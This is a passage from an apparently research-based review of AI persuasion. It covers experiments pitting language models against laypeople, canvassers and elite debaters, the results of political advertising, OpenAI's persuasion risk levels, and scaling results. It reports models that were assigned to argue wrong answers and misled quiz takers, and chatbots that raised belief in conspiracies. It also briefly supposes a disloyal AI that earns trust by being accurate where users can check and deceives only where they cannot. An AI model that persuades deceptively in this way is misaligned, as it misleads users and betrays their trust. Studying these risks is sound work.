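The experiments so far support part of each side's case. Supplying facts was among the most effective strategies for chatbots, as Mercier would expect if listeners weigh evidence. Simon and Altay were somewhat reassured by a study in which a chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as MKUltra. They suggested that AI might persuade best when the evidence supports its claims, though they warned that it can also cherry-pick facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe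 conspiracies*, have since shown that AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Being open to evidence is a poor defence against claims that only look like evidence, especially in a short chat with no time to check them, and this weakness now has experimental support. Maynard's explanation, that chatbots fail to trigger suspicion, is still conjecture.

### The record of human persuasion

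Political campaigns are among the most expensive attempts to change minds, and researchers have measured their effects carefully. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed campaign ads to some members of a representative sample of Americans and a car insurance ad to others. Participants then rated the candidate from 1 to 5 and said how they planned to vote.

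On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale four points wide, which equals about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect on voting was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.1, so the true effect could be zero.

A small average can hide large effects that cancel out, as when an ad wins over one party's voters and repels the other's. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found little. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. They estimated that the true effect on ratings varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. An unusually good ad, two standard deviations above average, would add about 0.19 points, or 4.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

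Some weekly estimates were much larger. The largest was 0.432 points, according to the *Errata*, which correct eight figures in the original article without changing its conclusions. That is equivalent to nearly 11 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who saw only that week might have thought a campaign had found an exceptionally persuasive ad, but the results varied no more than chance would explain in weekly samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people.

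These experiments measured the effect of one extra ad on people who already knew the candidates, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a whole campaign. Field experiments provide some of that evidence. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that ads shown on screens more than 1.1 million times had a small effect on actual vote share. Simon and Altay describe a study in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite a review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

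Sceptics add that history has no clear case of extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once, in one country, at a moment that suited them. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Salespeople depend more on finding likely buyers and making many attempts than on eloquence. Persuasion may have a low skill ceiling. In noughts and crosses, an extreme example, a superintelligent player can do no better than a careful child. Persuasion leaves more room for skill, but its results also depend on luck, events and a listener who may push back.

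The lack of examples is weak evidence that persuasion will stay limited, since politicians seldom get the chance to start again in another country. Readers of Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson may also see him as an exceptionally gifted persuader. But so many people seek power that a few would look gifted through luck alone.

Mercier agreed with Wiblin that AI would probably never become much more persuasive than the most persuasive people alive. He argued that most of the possible improvement in writing has already happened, because the gap between an untrained writer and a professional journalist is larger than the gap between that journalist and the best possible language model.

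If the ceiling on persuasion is low, AI should match the best human persuaders, pass them by a little and then stop improving, however much compute developers add. The results for static messages fit this well. In the large American experiment, AI-written messages moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points on average, about as much as human-written ones, according to Bocconi University's summary.

Chatbot conversations fit this case less well. Professionally made video ads on policy issues typically move opinion by about 4.5 points, according to an article on Brewminate, whereas the British chatbots averaged 9.4. The same article quotes Altay, a sceptic, as saying that the effects in two large chatbot studies published in December 2025 were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking to people one on one.

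In an experiment described by AEI, a US think tank, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters' ratings of the candidates 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points.

These results support Barnes's reply that human persuasion has been weak partly because one-to-one time is scarce. The propaganda studies she reviewed often involved only minutes of television a week. No campaign can afford to send an expert to talk to every voter, but software can hold any number of conversations at once. In the 2026 study that Clark covered, AI also out-persuaded experts in one-to-one conversations.

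Sceptics can still point out that the pro-Harris chatbot took about twelve times as much of each voter's time as a typical 30-second television ad, for four times the effect. Some of its advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. The experiments show that a conversation persuades more than an ad, but they don't establish Barnes's further claim that an AI in daily contact could influence people as a partner does.

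### Attention and exposure

Simon and Altay break the fear of AI propaganda into steps. Someone must use AI to produce more misleading than reliable content, that content must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then change their minds. They describe attention as the "main bottleneck". AI makes the first step cheaper, but there was never a shortage of misleading content.

Mercier gives the example of an opinion piece, which might cost a few thousand dollars to commission. Getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook would also be expensive, because perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will finish it. An AI can save the writer's fee, but it cannot make people read to the end.

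People also tend to choose the false stories they read. Mercier estimates that fake news makes up 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and says that people with extreme views consume most of it. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that people often adopt and spread religious and political beliefs because their group rewards them with status and trust. He rejects the idea that bad beliefs spread like viruses through passive victims. A chatbot can offer arguments, but it has a harder time offering status and trust within a group.

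Much influence travels in two steps, from the media to some people and from them to their friends. Mercier suspects that an argument personalised for one person will be harder to pass on, because it won't appeal to anyone else.

The most recent statement of the exposure argument is *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, by the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026). They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere. They think AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform how people see politics, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

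Simon and Altay see the 2024 elections as early confirmation that AI persuasion will stay limited, because the predicted wave of AI manipulation did not arrive. The elections took place, however, when few people used AI for political news. A survey they cite found that only 7% of people used generative AI for this purpose and 27% trusted it to do so. Low use and trust explain why AI had little influence in 2024, but both can change.

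If exposure is the main limit, the effects measured in experiments could keep rising for years without any visible change in elections or national polls. Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot cannot test this, because the payment ensures exposure. The argument would be weaker if many people chose to discuss politics with an AI, or if a campaign's chatbots stayed cheap and effective as the campaign grew.

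The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes it cheaper to expose people to persuasion. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports estimates from two experiments that chatbots persuade voters for $48 to $75 each, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional methods scale better for now, because a campaign can buy more television time but can't easily find another million people willing to chat.

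Mercier conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections, and that any advantage AI gained would probably come from this kind of personal exchange. Mercier doubted that anyone could scale it up, because people "just don't have that much time". Chatbots can now supply enough speakers for these conversations, but listeners' time is still limited.

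Persuaders may not need to ask for extra time if they can use conversations people are already having. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes companies putting ads into AI assistants. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus already carry them, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. This supports the claim that reaching people through AI is getting easier, but it does not show that someone who opens an assistant to plan dinner will be moved by a political argument.

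Exposure matters most when one actor controls what people see. Nyhan and colleagues expect some of AI's largest political effects where governments control its development and can build their preferred narratives into it. Mercier made a similar point about Russian propaganda on the invasion of Ukraine, which he thinks worked mainly by keeping out foreign media that might have changed people's minds. A government that controlled every assistant in its country would not have to compete for attention and could influence people without superhuman persuasive skill.

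## What counts as superhuman persuasion, and which tests AI has passed

People who predict superhuman persuasion and people who doubt it often have different abilities in mind. There are several levels of ability between an ordinary person's skill and superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, and researchers have tested AI only on the lower ones.

One attempt to mark the steps is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's original rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could supply at almost no cost, and it set four levels:

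- **Low:** the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it is about as persuasive as typical human content, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a "1:1 conversation with a typical randomly-assigned individual".
- **High:** it is about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act "on a belief that goes against their natural interest".

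A model could reach the medium level just by matching people, because the danger at that level comes from its low cost. OpenAI compared such a model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". It used the word "superhuman" only for the critical level. Altman had posted his forecast of superhuman persuasion eight weeks earlier. If he meant the word that way, the forecast has not come true, even though AI is now superhuman in the weak sense.

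The three tests Barnes proposed in *Risks from AI persuasion* are harder to classify because they measure trust and attachment. In her test of "highly competent persuasion", people learn in advance that they will talk to an AI with a simulated avatar, that it can produce realistic fake videos and that it may be lying. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them come to "trust this AI more than other sources of information" and continue to do so over the next few days.

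Her companion bot passes if, after some months, about half of its users have an emotional bond with it and it affects their opinions as much as a "fairly charismatic and opinionated" partner would. Its makers must also be able to choose the opinions it conveys. Her assistant bot passes if about half of its users expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news. Both bots would gain their influence through months of daily contact, so they belong near the upper end of the scale, alongside a whole campaign.

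| Definition of superhuman persuasion | Nearest published threshold | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better than an average person | OpenAI's medium level | Met |
| Better than paid or trained persuaders | None | Met in text conversations |
| Better than the best experts | None | Met in text conversations with the experts tested; a tie when the AI had to write at human length and speed |
| More effective than a whole campaign | OpenAI's high level; Barnes's companion and assistant bots | Nobody has tested it |
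| Able to convince most people of almost anything | OpenAI's critical level; Barnes's highly competent persuasion, which asks for less | Not met by any AI in published tests; nobody has run a full test |

### Better than an average person

By late 2022, language models could write short messages about as persuasive as an ordinary person's. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Stanford Department of Sociology) describes three experiments from that time, in which 4,829 Americans rated a policy before and after reading a short message. Some read messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, others read ones by laypeople, and control groups read neutral text. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI's messages could change attitudes as much as human ones on subjects such as smoking and gun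 control.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had participants debate live against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal details about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time. That gives odds of about 1.81 to 1, which is the 81% increase in odds that the abstract reports. GPT-4 won a smaller share of all comparisons once ties are counted, and the result covers only the version that had personal details.

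The 2026 study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. It consists of four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, and software immediately matched them with an AI or a live human persuader for a text conversation. Half of these conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI persuaders were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

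The ordinary people were 132 Prolific workers, representative of the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus. They moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points. The AI's effect was 8.2 points larger (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7), or nearly three times the size. AI has therefore clearly passed OpenAI's medium level, at least in conversation.

### Better than paid or trained persuaders

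An AI's win over crowd workers proves little if the workers hardly tried. Liu and colleagues (often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name) addressed this by paying both persuaders and the people they tried to persuade for success. They recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The other 354 were persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

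Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software assigned the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. The difference of 7.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 10.6. These raw rates exaggerate how much either persuader achieved, because people working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, most people would have chosen it anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure:

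| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Paid human | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people. They followed its wrong advice 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for wrong advice from humans.

The advantage also depended on the model. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the question types common to both experiments. People followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the human persuaders 59.3%, a gap that chance could explain. DeepSeek was reliably more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers.

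Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. The human persuaders' performance stayed level. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people followed Claude 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% of the time after it. There was no such drop when the misleading partner was human. This is an exploratory analysis of a short quiz, but it fits Mercier's view that people notice unreliable speakers and discount what they say.

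The human persuaders in this study had an incentive to persuade but no particular skill at it. They wrote an average of 14 words per chat, while Claude wrote 70. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a tournament to find proven persuaders. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, with the most persuasive advancing from each round to the next. Of the top tenth, 87 people took part in the main experiment. They could win prizes of up to £1,000 and received a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

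These tournament winners moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople, so selection and incentives made the human persuaders more effective. The AI still led by 5.6 points.

Professional experience made less difference than the tournament. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI beat them by 5.9 points. Canvassers normally rely on voice and presence, which a text chat removes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a doorstep.

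### Better than the best experts

The most demanding opponents were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They voted for the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, and the other groups then used the same policies. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them three weeks' notice, paid them for about eight hours of research each and let them practise on real participants.

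The debaters, who had trained for years to win arguments, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more, making its total effect about one and a half times theirs.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
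| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows pool all three experiments. Measured the same way, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching appeared to close about a third of it.

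The coaching tried to teach people using the AI that had beaten them, as human players of some board games have learned from AI. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

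To check whether any individual matched the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the method pulls extreme individual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

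The same estimates suggest that some people outside the experiment could beat the AI. The chance was highest for a new tournament winner, at 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Since tournament winners came from the top tenth of crowd workers, that is about one crowd worker in 11,000. If crowd workers resemble other adults, a country with 50 million adults would have several thousand such people. This calculation extrapolates a bell curve far beyond the data, and the true number could be zero. But it shows why beating every expert in an experiment differs from beating everyone alive, including people like Clinton and Jobs in Alexander's argument.

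The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers examined. The lead was largest among people who initially disagreed. The AI turned 48% of them into supporters, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Length, speed and the number of claims

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

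The slowed AI, whose messages matched a debater's in length and pace, was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage over experts therefore depended on producing far more text than a person can type.

More text allows more factual claims. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, excluding the slowed AI, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

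Claim counts still cannot be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims than before, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6 per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. The relationship with claims is roughly logarithmic, and the step from 4.6 claims to 12 is nearly as large in proportion as the step from 12 to 37, which was worth 4.2 points:

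4.2 × log(12 / 4.6) ÷ log(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points.

If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. It did not, so the debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, and expert skill still mattered.

The slowed AI differed from the normal one in length, timing and number of claims at once, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the number of claims. Participants also rated the slowed AI lower on several qualities. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were each about 11.8 points lower, and their ratings of how well it understood them were about 6.8 points lower. This fits the theory that information matters most, but does not rule out other causes. Extra claims might each persuade a little, raise the chance of reaching the one argument that suits the listener, or simply make the case look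 strong.

That last possibility matters because accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). The vigilant listeners Mercier describes may be good at judging an argument they have time to examine, but these participants faced dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes.

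Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that Claude led because it used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. The amount of information is the better-supported explanation, though the two studies set different tasks.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

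### Getting people to give money

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected donations for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant chatted with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had moved people to act in earlier research.

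People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI almost certainly did better. The claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

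The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. Most of its advantage came from larger gifts, as its donors gave 12.9 pence more each. Participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, such as helping people plan to act and explaining the impact of a gift. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

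This result suggests that AI persuasion can change people's behavior as well as their survey answers. But the stakes were low, and the money was a bonus the researchers had just given them. People might respond differently if asked for a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### Conditions that shaped the results

The human persuaders had several advantages in the experiments, including paid preparation, large prizes and, for the debaters, a choice of issues. Other conditions favored the AI, and some of those would change outside a study.

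The most important condition is that the debates were in text. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at about 150. In a spoken debate, an AI would have to talk slowly enough for listeners to follow, so it would lose most of the speed advantage that separated it from the experts. The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters suggests that a spoken contest would be much closer. Voice and presence could help people, but a realistic AI voice might work as well, so either side might win. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found video only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages.

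The chat software also slowed the human persuaders down. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep them from submitting AI-written text, and did not let them type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker on a real messaging app can paste in prepared answers. Some of the speed gap therefore comes from the software, although even with pasting, a person could not tailor a 294-word reply to each objection within a second.

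The AI started with the method that had worked best in earlier experiments, which was to supply information. The humans chose how to argue, and only the coached debaters saw the AI's instructions. This is a fair test of what a well-informed person could do with a commercial model, but it does not show how persuasive the same models are in everyday use, when nobody has told them to persuade.

Participants also did not know their persuaders and had volunteered to talk for pay. The AI has not had to compete with friends or doctors, whom people already trust. People who would never sign up for such a conversation might be harder to persuade, though the AI's lead held across most groups. The human persuaders did not include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, who might do better than debaters.

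Even with these limits, AI is superhuman in the weak sense for written conversations with strangers, under conditions that online campaigns and companies could partly reproduce.

### More effective than a whole campaign

No experiment has compared an AI with a complete campaign. Some researchers have compared chatbot conversations with campaign advertisements, but a campaign also has to decide whom to approach, reach them repeatedly and keep their support until they vote.

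The charity experiment measured persuasion in conversation, which is only one part of running a fundraising campaign. The AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person from 1,528 people, or about £325 in total, and the researchers had already found those people and paid them to take part. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. A test of this definition would give an AI and a fundraising firm the same budget and let each find its own donors.

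OpenAI's high level is similarly hard to test, because the company didn't define a country-wide change agent in its 2023 framework or explain how to compare a model with one. The scale also goes from an ordinary person to someone who can persuade a nation, with no level between them for an AI that beats professional persuaders one at a time. The 2026 results fall in that gap, showing that AI has passed the medium level but not that it has reached the high one.

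Barnes's companion and assistant bots are easier to define but just as untested. A suitable trial would follow users for months and compare the AI's influence with that of a human partner or friend.

### What became of OpenAI's persuasion levels

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk in every category was medium or lower after safeguards. By April 2025 its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A high rating would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the risk.

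That month the company removed persuasion from the framework and abolished the low and medium levels for every category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions.

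*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, lists other ways OpenAI planned to address persuasion risks, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, published rules for how its models should behave, and investigations of misuse. These measures address how people use the models after release and do not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

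Observers disagreed about whether this was enough. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, founder of an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, who called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and the harm is less clear-cut than a biological attack. On the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticized OpenAI for dropping persuasion entirely instead of keeping it under study.

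The 2026 experiments weaken the argument that persuasion is hard to test, because they compared AI with several kinds of human expert. OpenAI's case now rests mainly on the size and speed of the harm. Under its definition, an AI that changed the result of an election might not count as a severe danger if nobody died and the economy did not suffer. Whether that definition is sensible depends on values as much as on AI's abilities.

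OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion to its safety rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for "Harmful manipulation", alongside tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes this to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, most urgently in cybersecurity.

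### Able to convince most people of almost anything

Nothing researchers have measured comes close to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. In the 2026 experiments, 52% of initial opponents remained unconvinced after a conversation with the AI, even though the topics were ordinary policies that debaters had picked because they thought them easy to argue for. A belief that conflicts with a person's religion, loyalties or livelihood would presumably be much harder to instill.

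The quiz experiment comes closest to testing OpenAI's critical level, because quiz takers who accepted a wrong answer lost money. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, or about 15 answers in every 100. The stakes were small, and a newer model than the 2024 one tested might do better. But convincing almost anyone would mean changing nearly all of the answers that people would otherwise have got right, with much more at stake for them than a quiz bonus.

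The quiz also resembled Barnes's test of highly competent persuasion in that participants knew their partner might mislead them. Claude's influence fell as they gained experience with it, whereas her test requires trust that lasts for days. But Claude had to argue for wrong answers about half the time, which made it easy to catch. An AI trying to earn trust would be accurate on everything its user could check and would limit any deception to what the user couldn't, as the politician's adviser does in the scenario of a disloyal AI.

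Researchers could run Barnes's test now without persuading anyone of anything harmful. They could warn volunteers, let them talk to an AI for as long as they wished, and then record whose advice they sought during the following week. To pass, the AI would need to win over about half of them. A test of the critical level would have to lead people to act against their own interests on important matters, which no ethics committee is likely to allow.

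## How persuasiveness has changed with model size and model generation

By 2026 AI could out-persuade expert debaters in text conversations. Researchers have compared the persuasiveness of models of very different sizes, first with single messages and then with conversations, and of commercial models released a few months apart. The results suggest gains of a few percentage points for each large step, but the studies differ on what causes the gains.

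### Single messages

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 US adults. Twenty-two of the models were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were among the best commercial models of the time. Their sizes are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

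The researchers briefly post-trained every open model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that size would be the main difference between them. In a pilot with 2,325 people, messages from a model trained this way were as persuasive as those from a version that Meta had post-trained far more extensively.

Each model then wrote three arguments of about 200 words on each of ten US policies, making 720 messages in all. The policies included abolishing the electoral college and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One participant in five read no message, one in twenty read a message by a person, and the rest read one by an AI.

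The line that the researchers fitted to the results is

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / average size).

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The second number, 1.26 (0.65 to 1.87), is the gain for each natural-log unit of size. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds

1.26 × ln(10) = 1.26 × 2.303 = 2.9 points,

with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3, and a doubling adds 0.9.

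The line's height is less certain than its slope. Hackenburg and colleagues give the average model size as 37.9 billion parameters, the arithmetic mean of the 24 models' sizes. If their software centred the data on the mean of the logarithms of those sizes, as is usual, the 5.77-point estimate applies to a model of about 6 billion parameters, and the whole line is about 2.3 points higher, with the same slope.

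No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, one for each policy, which had already proved persuasive in an earlier experiment. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the human writers and the two commercial models, and Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B.

This is hard to reconcile with the fitted line, which predicts a gap between those two models of 1.26 × ln(300/7) = 4.7 points. Small samples may be part of the explanation. The researchers split readers of the AI-written messages equally among four size groups, and the group of smallest models had 14 members, so each of those models had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.8 points, so the experiment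 could easily miss a gap of 2 points but would usually detect one of 4.7.

The line may therefore overstate the difference between good models and the best ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by fitting other curves. A log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, fitted slightly better than the straight line. When they predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the levelling curve and 1.47 for the line. A simpler test found no bend in the line. If the two commercial models have about 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest, the evidence for levelling off is stronger. The curves differ little over the measured range but separate quickly beyond it.

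After the researchers allowed for model size, the persuasiveness of individual messages still varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is more than a tenfold increase in parameters adds. Results also depended on the policy. In the experiment's first write-up, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) show that messages about veterans' healthcare had large effects that grew markedly with model size, while those about affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off. A different set of ten policies could therefore have produced a noticeably different slope.

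### What larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why larger models were more persuasive. They had GPT-4 give each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. GPT-4's scores agreed with those of human raters 96% of the time.

Models with an average score of 2 or less had no persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. None of the other features examined, such as length, readability and emotional or moral language, predicted which models persuaded best. Adjusting for the score shrank the link between model size and persuasiveness towards zero, and the link was no longer statistically significant.

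On this account, very small models persuade badly because they write muddled text or argue for the wrong side, and larger models persuade better mainly because they avoid these errors. Both commercial models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not improve their persuasiveness in this way.

In their 2024 write-up, the researchers concluded that model size seemed to increase persuasiveness only by making models better at completing the task. In the published 2025 version, they wrote more cautiously that this explanation was consistent with the data but unproven, because they had not randomly assigned coherence and the task-completion score might be a proxy for something they did not measure. The score also has a maximum of 3, so it cannot distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one. If the largest models have finer skills, a 200-word message may be too short to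 show them.

### Conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how persuasiveness grows with scale in conversations, which give a model more opportunity to persuade. Their British experiments covered models from 7.2 × 10²¹ to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of effective compute.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
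| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The July 2025 preprint reports the same three slopes, but the difference between the last two rows is −1.41 in the preprint and −1.39 in the accepted version.

The open models give the cleanest estimate of what scale does. From the smallest to the largest, compute rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the fitted gain over that range is

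1.83 × 3.7 = 6.8 points.

Scale therefore made a large difference between the weakest and strongest open models, even though a further tenfold increase adds less than 2 points.

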